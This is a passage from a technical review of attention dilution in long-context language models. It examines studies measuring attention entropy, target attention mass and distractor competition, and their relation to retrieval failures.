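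These gains are consistent with high entropy causing the failures, but neither method changed only entropy. The prefix also altered the keys, and selection removed most of the distractors. In some settings selection pushed entropy below its normal level without restoring normal accuracy. Keeping one piece instead of two, which concentrates attention further, lowered accuracy on the recall tasks to 21.6%. Outside the text-prediction task, giving the model the keys from normal reading did not always work better than the other two methods, which suggests that parallel encoding had damaged the values as well.

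*BEE-RAG* (2025) tries to control entropy directly. It adds a balancing term to the attention scores to keep entropy steady as the input grows, in the expectation that this will keep performance steady too. But a head's entropy can stay constant while its attention moves from the target to a distractor.

### Entropy and accuracy under normal reading

Measurements from 2026 on models that read their context normally give mixed results. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured attention entropy in five open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, as they worked step by step through tasks such as rearranging a list by swapping neighboring items. In each model, higher entropy was associated with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. These tasks test whether a model can keep track of a changing state, which is different from finding a fact in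 a long text.

Guo and colleagues warn that part of the correlation arises because entropy and accuracy both depend on depth, the number of steps into the task. Later steps have more text before them, which tends to raise entropy. They are also more likely to be wrong, partly because errors carry over. A step was 2.9 times as likely to contain an error if the previous step did. Entropy and accuracy would therefore correlate even if neither affected the other. Comparing correct and incorrect steps at the same depth would remove this problem.

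Here too, longer text alone could account for much of the increase in entropy. Entropy rose by at least 0.023 bits per step (one bit is 0.69 nats), or about half a bit between steps 20 and 40. If every step adds the same amount of text, the context nearly doubles over those steps, which raises the maximum possible entropy by almost a full bit.

Even by the team's own estimate, rising entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors required by their model. They attribute the rest to declining attention on the tokens that hold the relevant information, but they did not measure that decline.

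A study of actual retrieval found a weaker connection. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained small models with either many narrow attention heads or a few wide ones, keeping the total number of attention parameters the same. They tested the models on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, and measured entropy at context lengths of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens as the models began to answer.

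The models with the narrowest heads had the highest entropy and the lowest average score, 31.3 out of 100, as dilution would predict. But models with medium and wide heads had similar entropy and different average scores, 35.5 and 41.2. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Tokui and colleagues conclude that sharper attention may contribute to better retrieval but does not fully explain the advantage of wide heads.

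Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, with small differences in architecture. Models with higher attention entropy tended to do better on long-context tests. So did models with stronger attention sinks, and sink strength accounted for 38% of the variance in scores.

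Both patterns may stem from QK norm, which some of the models used to rescale queries and keys to a standard size before the dot product. These models had lower entropy, weaker sinks and worse long-context scores. QK norm could have harmed performance in some other way and changed the entropy as a side effect. Bertsch and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models with QK norm had higher entropy, so its effect on entropy may depend on the rest of the model. They measured entropy on ordinary documents such as books and government reports, without a question to answer, so their figures describe general reading more than retrieval.

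### What an average hides

Most of these studies average entropy over many heads, even though individual heads can behave very differently. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In some heads, which the paper calls rigid, entropy stayed below 0.00001 throughout the text, meaning that all but about a millionth of the attention fell on one token. In other heads, entropy rose and fell from passage to passage. A head could be rigid on one input and not on another, so researchers cannot identify the informative heads once and reuse the list for every text.

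The measured entropy also depends on the order of averaging. Guo and colleagues computed the entropy of each head and then averaged the entropies, while Li and colleagues averaged the attention shares of all heads in a layer and then computed the entropy. If each of 32 heads puts all its attention on a different token, the first method gives 0 and the second gives log 32, or about 3.5 nats.

Attention entropy also varies across layers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured it in small models on texts of up to 512 tokens. In OPT-1.3B it fell from 3.91 nats in the first layer to 0.79 near the last. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it rose from 0.91 in an early layer to 2.25 in the middle, then fell to 1.02 near the end. For Llama-3.3-70B, Guo and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy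 was −0.42 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.74 in the last. They take this as indirect evidence that depth does not fully explain the correlation. But entropy may track depth more closely in the later layers, which would produce the same pattern.

Attention sinks distort the measurement further. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the largest share of attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token took 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. They point out that a strong sink pushes entropy towards zero wherever it sits in the text.

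A head can have low entropy without favoring any of the tokens that carry content. Suppose it gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 others. Its entropy is 1.2 nats, about the same as an even spread over three or four tokens. If the first token's share fell to 0.5, entropy would rise to 5.3 nats, which looks like severe dilution, even though every other token, including the target, would receive five times as much attention.

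One remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the remaining shares before computing entropy. This matters most when comparing architectures. In the model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, adding a gate to the attention output reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. That change alone could raise entropy considerably, even if the model divided the rest of its attention in the same proportions as before.

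Sinks can also affect simpler measurements. Dangal and Shakya measured how much attention tokens give to earlier tokens at various distances. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention at exactly 100 tokens appeared to be 3.7 times as high as at five tokens, because their sampling could place the earlier token at the start of the text, where the sink is. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

### Focused on the wrong token

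Even a perfect measurement of a single head's entropy would be a weak test of dilution. The table compares three possible heads in a 10,000-token context where the target is a 50-token passage about the first physics laureate. Each head spreads its remaining attention evenly over the rest of the text.

| Where most of the attention goes | Entropy in nats | Target's attention mass |
|---|---|---|
| 98% on the name of another laureate | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
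| 95% spread evenly over the target | 4.38 | 0.95 |
| 95% spread evenly over a 50-token distractor | 4.38 | 0.0003 |

The head with the lowest entropy would copy the wrong name. The head that attends to the whole target has much higher entropy, but nearly all the content it passes on is relevant. It has the same entropy as the head that attends to a distractor of the same length, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the attention shares, not on which tokens receive them.

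Broad attention can also be useful in real models. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count how often something occurs in a long text, and found heads that spread their attention over many of the occurrences. When the researchers switched off the four strongest of these heads, the model counted correctly on 7% of 100 inputs, compared with an average of 15% in control tests. The difference is modest and accuracy was low throughout, but it suggests that the broad heads contributed to the count. The study measured the total attention on the occurrences separately from how evenly the head divided it among them, which avoids the ambiguity of ordinary entropy.

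*When Long Helps Short* (2025) found higher entropy while two models were reasoning than while they were answering. Length alone would tend to produce the opposite result, since the answer comes later and has more text before it. The paper interprets the broad attention during reasoning as a way to consider varied information before narrowing it down to an answer.

High entropy can still rule out that a head is focusing sharply on a short target. If a head's entropy is 8 nats over a context of 10,000 tokens, a one-token target can receive at most about 18% of the attention, and a 50-token target at most about 35%. But entropy cannot show whether the attention is spread out because of extra distractors, a weaker attention sink, or a lower score for the target. Distinguishing these causes requires measuring the target's attention score and attention mass.

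## Does the attention left on the target predict when retrieval fails?

Small open models tend to put little attention on the target when they answer incorrectly. Two 2026 studies measured this directly, but neither establishes that dilution caused the failures. In one, most failures occurred when the context gave several answers to the same question. In the other, the target's attention score had fallen sharply before the softmax divided up the attention.

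### A secret code among similar sentences

In Liu's experiment, every context contains one target sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The prompt ends with a question about the river's code, followed by the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to supply the number.

The experiment varied the filler text around the target while holding the target's position and the total length constant. The neutral version used random numbers, random words or a single repeated sentence. The competing version used sentences worded like the target, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. A further version tested a different explanation by hiding the filler from the model's attention.

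Liu measured failure by the loss, which is how much the added text lowers the log-probability of the right code compared with a short context with only the target and the question. A loss of 0.69 nats means the added text halved the probability of the right code, and a loss of 4.6 nats means the probability fell to a hundredth of what it was.

Liu measured the attention mass on the target from the last token of the prompt, averaged over the eight heads in each model that put the most attention on the target in the short context. An average over all heads would include many that have nothing to do with retrieval and could hide the effect.

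Neutral filler did almost no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and its median loss never exceeded 0.006 nats. Three of the other four models did similarly well with up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens and had an accuracy of 0.91.

These results are evidence against the idea that many weak tokens are enough to make retrieval fail, at least at these lengths and with filler this different from the target. Liu does not report how much attention the target kept under neutral filler. The margin may have been wide enough to preserve that attention, or the models may have retrieved the target despite some dilution.

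By contrast, sentences worded like the target reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to between 0.11 and 0.21 in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and its median loss rose with length from 2.82 to 4.76 nats. The target's average attention mass also fell, from between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short context, depending on the model, to between 0.17 and 0.31 among the competing sentences.

Liu then compared attention and length as predictors of the loss across 126,473 trials. The table shows how much of the variance in loss a straight-line fit explains, using the logarithm of either the inverse attention mass or the length. The last two columns give the mean loss in contexts without and with a conflicting statement, such as a second code for the river.

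| Model | Explained by attention | Explained by length | Loss without conflict | Loss with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 8% | 0.34 | 3.24 |

Attention predicted retrieval failure far better than length did, but the narrow range of lengths limited how much length could explain. All these contexts had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so the longest was only four times the length of the shortest. A separate test at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens also covered only a fourfold range. In that test, attention explained 32% of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% in Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which Liu tested up to its limit of 8,000 tokens, attention explained 45% and length 18%.

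The relationship also has a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the target's attention mass fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short context, and then rose steeply. If this threshold applied to all kinds of distractors, attention on the target could fall a good deal before a model's answers got worse.

### Questions with no right answer

Conflicting statements account for most of the loss. They arose by chance when a randomly drawn noun matched the one in the question. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 in contexts without conflicting statements and 0.25 to 0.52 in contexts with at least one. In a separate test, Liu inserted up to five sentences with the same wording but always a different noun. The number of inserted sentences explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss.

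When two sentences give different codes for the river, nothing in the prompt shows which is correct, because the target has no label and its position is random. Even a perfect reader could only guess, as in the secret-code test by Ghaffari and colleagues, and would do best to give each code the same probability. With n conflicting statements, that probability is 1/(n + 1), so the lowest possible average loss is log(n + 1) if the model is nearly certain of the code in the short context. The table compares this minimum with the measured loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

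| Conflicting statements | Measured loss | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half of the loss was therefore unavoidable. The proportion is higher in long contexts, which contain more conflicting statements. Contexts of 32,768 tokens contained 50.5 conflicting statements on average, so about 3.9 of the 4.76 nats were unavoidable. If the number of conflicting statements grows in proportion to length, a context of 8,000 tokens has about 12.6, and 2.6 of the 2.82 nats would be unavoidable.

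The rest of the loss may not come from distraction either. Suppose a model is given two codes, picks one at random and gives it 93% of the probability. It will be right half the time, which is the best possible accuracy, but its average loss will be 1.37 nats, the same as the measured value. Overconfidence in an arbitrary choice could explain the entire loss from a single conflicting statement.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because Liu does not define accuracy. Random guessing among about 50 codes would be right about 2% of the time, but the lowest reported accuracy is 11%. Liu may have scored something easier than the whole code, such as its first digit.

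Ambiguous questions also inflate the correlation between attention and loss. If a head attends equally to all n + 1 statements about the river, the target's mass is proportional to 1/(n + 1). Its negative logarithm then rises by log(n + 1), the same amount as the lowest possible loss, so attention would predict the loss perfectly even in a model whose retrieval was flawless. In the five tested models, the loss rose 1.4 to 4 times as fast as in this ideal case, which could again reflect overconfidence.

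The threshold of 0.35 may have the same origin. If one conflicting statement takes half the attention that the target would otherwise receive, the target's attention mass falls from about 0.7 to 0.35. If it falls any further, the conflicting code receives more attention than the correct one. The threshold would then be specific to contexts with one conflicting statement, not a minimum that retrieval always requires. Neutral filler might push the target's mass well below 0.35 without causing errors, because it contains no other code for the model to choose.

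After accounting for attention, the number of conflicting statements adds at most 4 percentage points to the explained variance. This would happen if conflicting statements cause retrieval failures by drawing attention away from the target, but also if earlier layers determined which code the model would give and the selected heads then attended to the sentence containing it. Liu did not change attention to test whether the answers would change, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

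Contexts without conflicting statements are a fairer test of dilution, and in these, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. This supports dilution only weakly, but it is not evidence against it, because the models rarely failed in such contexts, so there was little variance to explain. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflicting statement, so the experiment does not show how attention and loss are related in long contexts full of similar distractors when the question has a single right answer.

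Ghaffari and colleagues tested this kind of question, but they didn't measure attention in the larger models. They first showed that labels make a large difference. Gemma 3 4B had failed in a third of the trials with a single conflicting code, but it found the right code every time among up to 100 others in the same format when these had a different label, such as "backup code".

In a harder test, the context contained 300 records with the same wording, each about a different character, so the question had only one right answer. One record, for example, named the castle of a character from a fantasy novel. At about 20,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 32 of 36 questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60. Both answered every question correctly when the other records were about unrelated objects.

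The result for Claude is less certain because the team excluded about a third of its calls, which had failed for technical reasons. Still, similar distractors evidently can cause errors when the question is clear, though far fewer than in the long competing contexts of Liu's experiment. GPT-4.1 cited the right record in both of its errors, so it had found the target.

### Searching through 10,000 documents

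Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured attention in BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that searches a whole collection of documents in its context. The context contains up to 10,000 short passages, or about a million tokens, and each passage has a random four-digit code. Given a web search query from the MS MARCO dataset, the model has to output the code of the passage that answers it. Its training contexts contained 256 passages each.

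BlockSearch processes each passage separately and restarts the position numbering each time. Only the query attends to all the passages. The target's representation is therefore the same wherever it appears in the context, so position bias can't explain any failure.

The team measured attention at the last token of the query, just before the model outputs the code. They focused on layer 19 of 28. When they converted each layer's output directly into a prediction, the predictions began to settle on a first digit at this layer.

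One measure is the target's share of the layer's attention output. This output is a weighted sum over tokens, so it can be split into a part from the target's tokens and a part from all the others. The share is the length of the target's part divided by the length of the whole output vector. It improves on attention mass by accounting for the tokens' value vectors as well as their attention weights.

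The other measures rank the passages by their attention scores before the softmax. In each attention head, the team scored a passage by its highest-scoring token. They then checked whether the target ranked first when they summed these scores over the layer's 16 heads, and whether it ranked first in at least one head.

| Passages | Right answers | Target's share of layer-19 output | Target first in summed scores | Target first in at least one head |
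|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 6% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0% | 8% |

As the number of passages grew from 500 to 10,000, the length of the whole output vector that layer 19 wrote into the residual stream fell by only about a third, but almost none of the vector still came from the target. The same happened in a second version of BlockSearch, built on the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2, where the target's share fell from 0.64 to less than 0.01. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the failure to attention dilution.

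Attention and accuracy fall together, but less closely than the table might suggest. With 2,500 passages, the target's attention mass in the relevant heads was only about 0.10, far below the threshold Liu found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet BlockSearch still answered 43.8% of the queries correctly. These figures are also medians for each collection size, so we can't tell from them whether the queries that failed were those where the target lost the most attention.

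### Scores that fall before the softmax

The ranking results are a problem for the dilution explanation. With 10,000 passages, the summed pre-softmax scores in layer 19 never ranked the target first, and for 92% of the queries no head in the layer did. The softmax denominator cannot affect these rankings. If the denominator in layer 19 were the only cause of retrieval failure, the target would still have the highest score but would receive too little attention.

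A row in one of the paper's results tables lists the target as first in at least one head for nearly every query at every collection size, but the paper's text and other measurements contradict that row.

With 5,000 passages, the target came first in at least one head more often than the model gave the right answer. Gollapudi and colleagues take this as a sign that heads find the target and the model then fails to use it. But success in any one of 16 heads is a generous standard, because later layers would have to pick out the head that was right. By the stricter standard of summed scores, the heads succeeded only 6% of the time, while the model answered correctly 18.8% of the time.

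Data in an appendix to the paper can be used to estimate how much of the lost attention comes from the number of passages. In the six layer 19 heads that carry the retrieval signal, the target's median attention mass fell from 0.82 with 500 passages to 0.002 with 10,000. The logarithm of the target's odds (its mass divided by the mass of everything else) fell by 7.94.

Having 20 times as many passages with similar scores would lower this logarithm by log 20, or 3.00. The remaining 4.94 comes from a fall in the target's score relative to the other passages. The first effect alone would still have caused a large loss, but it would have left the target with an attention mass of about 0.20, a hundred times the measured 0.002.

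One possible reason the relative score falls is that larger collections contain stronger competitors. The full collection of 10,000 passages contains the target for each of 400 queries, along with 24 distractors, the wrong passages that an embedding model judged most similar to that query. The smaller collections contain all 400 targets and a random sample of the distractors. A 500-passage collection therefore includes an average of only about 0.25 of each query's own distractors, compared with all 24 in the full collection.

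So the collection grew 20-fold while the number of these similar distractors grew almost a hundredfold. In an example from *The First Drop of Ink*, attention on the target drops by 76% once 10 of 100 distractor documents are hard ones. Having more distractors, and more similar ones, also makes it more likely that at least one will outrank the target, even if the target's score does not change.

But the target's own highest score in the six heads fell from 25.3 to 13.9. BlockSearch processes each passage separately, so other passages cannot alter the target's keys. The drop must therefore have come from the query vector.

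The scores of the other passages also fell. The logarithm of their summed exponentials fell by more than 2, even though there were 20 times as many of them. The softmax denominator in these heads therefore shrank, and the target lost attention because its own exponential shrank much faster.

The query vector in layer 19 depends on everything that lower layers have added to the residual stream, including what their attention heads read from the passages. If those heads mostly passed on content from the wrong passages, the query would match the target less well, and dilution in lower layers would be an indirect cause of the low scores in layer 19.

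However, the rankings in lower layers were already poor. With 10,000 passages, the best layer was layer 11, where at least one head ranked the target first for 14% of the queries. Layer 11 is also where the model normally starts to pick out the target. Similar distractors that outranked the target there could have damaged the query even if weak tokens contributed nothing. A third possibility is that a model trained on 256 passages produces unsuitable queries when given about 40 times as many.

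One way to separate these effects would be to save the query vector from a run with 500 passages and apply it to the keys of all 10,000. The target would then keep its original score, and any remaining loss of attention or rank would come from the added passages. Repeating this for each layer would show where the query starts to deteriorate.

### A comparison without shared attention

Some of the fall in accuracy is unrelated to language models. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a dense retriever from the same base model. The retriever turns the query and each passage into separate vectors, one for each text, and selects the passage whose vector is closest to the query's. No softmax divides attention among the passages, so adding passages can cause ranking errors but not dilution.

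The team also gave the MS MARCO task to Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, without any special training. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each system chose the right passage. The last two columns are for HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia passages, either of which counted as right.

| Passages | BlockSearch, MS MARCO | Dense retriever, MS MARCO | Gemini-3-flash, MS MARCO | BlockSearch, HotpotQA | Dense retriever, HotpotQA |
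|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 92.2 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 13.0 | 87.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.5 | 79.5 |

Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. The dense retriever, which cannot suffer from dilution across passages, fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%, and stayed within four points of Gemini at every size. Gemini's drop is therefore not strong evidence that dilution also affects large commercial models. Researchers cannot check whether Gemini failed for a different reason than the retriever, because its interface hides its attention.

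Some of the apparent errors on MS MARCO may also be acceptable answers. An embedding model chose the distractors for their similarity to the query, and a passage that closely resembles the query may well answer it. Gollapudi and colleagues trained on data with such passages removed but describe no similar step for the test collection. If some distractors are valid answers, adding more of them lowers any system's score, much as conflicting statements did in Liu's experiment.

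On HotpotQA with 10,000 passages, the dense retriever still found a correct passage for 79.5% of the questions, while BlockSearch did so for only 0.5%. The task was still feasible, so something specific to BlockSearch must have failed, and changes to its attention mechanism closed most of the gap. However, the measurements of attention scores and output shares come from MS MARCO, where the mechanism's effect is confounded with the growing difficulty of the task.

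A language model can also avoid the collapse. MSA-4B scored 75.5% on HotpotQA with 10,000 passages. It has about seven times as many parameters as BlockSearch, uses sparse attention and was trained on much longer contexts, and any of these differences could explain its advantage.

### Larger models

Attention measurements from models with more than 3 billion parameters show a similar association. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard* that the attention mass on the target fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in six text classifiers as the input grew 128-fold. They also found that more attention on the target went with better detection even at equal length, with a partial correlation of 0.56.

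*LongCrafter* (2026) compared several sets of training data for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models trained on its data gave the target the most attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and found it almost every time regardless of position. With other training data, accuracy fell as the target moved later in the context, to about 71% for one version of Llama and 40% for one version of Qwen. Training changed both attention and accuracy, so the comparison cannot show that the extra attention caused the higher accuracy.

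The evidence from much larger models is limited to test scores, which don't measure attention. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B got worse at using evidence as contexts got longer, and did better when the evidence came later. This confirms that the problem persists in a model with 12 billion parameters.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports one model's scores at the same test length before and after further training. The model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, has 120 billion parameters and combines attention with another type of layer. After a stage of training on software engineering with contexts of 256,000 tokens, it scored 33.5 on the RULER tasks at one million tokens. A further 9 billion tokens of training, with contexts of up to a million tokens, raised its score to 81.0.

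The softmax divided attention among the same number of tokens before and after this training, so the number of tokens alone cannot have determined the lower score. The training may have reduced dilution by giving targets a wider margin, or it may have improved how the model used the information it retrieved.

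## Do many unrelated tokens do the damage, or a few similar ones?

Attention dilution can come from many weakly matching tokens (dilution by number) or from a smaller amount of text that matches the question almost as well as the target does (dilution by competition). Liu's finding that neutral filler did almost no harm is evidence against dilution by number. Experiments that hold length fixed and vary only the distractors' content mostly support dilution by competition, but removing unrelated passages sometimes helps more than competition can explain.

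### Replacing a tenth of the filler

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang tested four open models on four sets of questions, including Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each context held a passage with the answer, shuffled among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. There were three kinds of distractor. The neutral filler repeated a few sentences such as "The grass is green." The random distractors came from anywhere in Wikipedia. The similar distractors were Wikipedia passages that matched the question in a keyword search, excluding any that a language model judged to contain the answer.

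The team kept the context length fixed and varied the proportion of similar distractors, using either filler or random passages for the rest. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens when the rest is filler.

| Model | 0% similar | 1% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
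| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the part of the total loss that occurs by the time 10% of the distractors are similar ones. It would be 0.1 if accuracy fell in a straight line. (The paper's text gives 0.58 as the value for Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy tables show that it belongs to Llama-3.1-8B.)

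Competition for attention can explain these losses, but so can a later failure, in which the model finds the target but gives a plausible wrong answer suggested by a similar passage. Dilution by number cannot explain them, because the number of tokens never changed, and neither can position bias, because the passages were in random order.

The early losses are steep, but they don't always come from a few passages. At this length, 10% of the distractors is about a hundred passages and 1% is about ten. With ten similar passages, the smallest model lost 20 points, but the two mid-sized models lost almost nothing. In a 4,000-token context, where 10% is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same with them (89.5%) as without them (89.0%).

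### How one token can outweigh hundreds

The paper explains the shape of the decline with its two-margin version of the softmax formula. Each similar token that replaces a filler token adds the same amount to the denominator, but each addition reduces the target's attention mass by less than the one before. If the denominator grows from 1 to 2, the mass halves, but if it grows from 10 to 11, the mass falls by only 9%. As the proportion of similar text rises, the mass therefore drops steeply and then flattens out. In a long context, the steepness depends almost entirely on how many filler tokens it takes to add as much to the denominator as one similar token.

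To estimate that number, the team measured margins in retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of attention heads that look up relevant text in the context. They picked out these heads using 50 questions and measured the margins on 150 others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the target's average attention score was about 7 to 10 points above that of filler, but only 2 to 3 points above that of similar passages. The gap between the two margins averaged 5.83, so one similar token adds as much to the denominator as about 340 filler tokens (e^5.83).

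If 10% of the distractor tokens are similar, they account for 97% of the distractors' total weight. At 1%, they account for 77%. The gap also shrank as the share of similar text grew, from 8.0 at 1% to 4.1 at 90%. One similar token therefore had as much weight as about 3,000 filler tokens in the first case and about 60 in the second, which makes the early part of the curve even steeper.

The figure of 340 is a rough estimate because it comes from scores averaged over whole passages. The few highest-scoring tokens in a passage contribute far more to the denominator than the passage's average score suggests, so two passages with the same average can receive very different amounts of attention.

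The formula also treats the target as a single token. With a margin of 8.5 over filler, a one-token target would get only 4% of the attention among 128,000 filler tokens, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 87%. A target passage of 125 tokens, each with the same margin, would get 83%. If 1% of the filler tokens are replaced by similar ones, over which the target's margin is only 2.5, that share falls to 49%. It falls to 10% when 10% are replaced, and to 1% when all of them are.

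Llama's accuracy has the same general shape as the estimated mass, but it falls much less. At 1% similar text, the estimated mass has dropped by two fifths and accuracy by only 1.5 points. Part of the difference may be due to answers from memory, which do not depend on attention to the target.

### Removing unrelated passages also helps

If similar passages dominate the denominator, removing them should help far more than removing random ones. Gao and colleagues tested this by shortening a 131,000-token context in two ways. In one, they started with 80% similar and 20% random passages and removed the similar ones in steps of about 20,000 tokens. In the other, they started with 20% similar and 80% random passages and removed the random ones.

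In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods raised accuracy by nearly the same amount until 47,000 tokens were left. They diverged only at 27,000 tokens, when similar passages made up 3% of the first context and 97% of the second. The team concluded that most of the benefit of filtering comes from shortening the context.

The two contexts gave similar accuracy at 47,000 tokens partly because of the experiment's design. At that length, similar passages made up 44% of one context and 56% of the other, so almost any theory would predict similar accuracy. The rise in accuracy when the team removed only random passages still needs an explanation.

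That filter removed about 80,000 random tokens but kept all of the roughly 26,000 similar ones. If a random token weighed as little as a filler token, the similar ones would supply about 99% of the distractors' weight. Removing the random text would then shrink the denominator by only about 1%, and accuracy should hardly change, while the other filter would shrink it by about four fifths.

But random passages may receive more attention than filler. The paper's appendix reports margins only for filler and similar passages, so the figure of 340 may not apply to random text, and the accuracy results suggest it doesn't. With 128,000 tokens and no similar passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.0% of Natural Questions correctly among filler and 44.5% among random passages. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% among filler and 49.0% among random passages. Unrelated Wikipedia passages contain names and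 dates that could partly match a question, unlike the filler, which repeats a sentence about grass.

A smaller margin for random passages still cannot explain all the results. The two filters would raise the target's odds by the same factor only if a random token had as much weight as a similar one. In that case, replacing random passages with similar ones should not change accuracy. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 82.5% to 66.0% when similar passages replaced the first 10% of random ones.

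Some of the paper's conditions contain the same number of similar tokens at different lengths, so its accuracy tables allow another test. The table below shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Total length | Similar tokens | Other tokens | Accuracy if the others are filler | Accuracy if the others are random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 102,000 | 26,000 | 64.1% | 63.4% |
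| 128,000 | 26,000 | 102,000 | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| 64,000 | 26,000 | 38,000 | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| 32,000 | 26,000 | 6,000 | 75.1% | 73.6% |

When the rest of the context was random passages, cutting the similar tokens to a quarter without changing the total length raised accuracy by only about 1 point. Halving the total length while keeping all 26,000 similar tokens raised it by 9 points. If random tokens weigh much less than similar ones, the simple formula predicts that cutting the similar tokens would help more.

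Dilution by the number of tokens doesn't fit the results well either. Nearly all of the improvement came from cutting the context from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens, and halving it again made almost no difference. If every token had the same weight, each halving should raise the target's odds by the same factor. Removing filler also helped in the first halving, although filler should barely affect the softmax denominator.

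Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with larger gains. In Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy on Natural Questions varied by no more than 2 points across the three context lengths that included 26,000 similar tokens, regardless of what text made up the rest.

A loss that appears only near the longest length tested, and mainly in the smaller models, looks more like the result of too little training on such lengths. For example, the target's margin might shrink in very long contexts because the model rarely had to match a question with such distant text during training. Measuring the margins at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, with random passages as well as filler, would test this. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also reports losses when whitespace replaces the distractors, which competition cannot explain.

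In a third experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the context while keeping the proportion of similar passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts at all three proportions. They attribute this to length, but the number of similar passages also fell, so less competition would also be expected to raise accuracy. The three curves nearly overlap, however, which is evidence against the formula. A context of 108,000 tokens with 20% similar text has as many similar tokens as one of 27,000 with 80%, so the formula gives the target about the same attention in both, but accuracy was higher in the shorter context.

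### Other comparisons at the same length

Smaller models also show a competition effect in much shorter contexts. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on sets of 20 passages of 50 words each, about 1,500 tokens in total. In one version, the 19 distractors were the passages that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the other, low-ranked passages replaced 15 of them. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

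| Model | Target only | 19 similar distractors | 4 similar and 15 low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

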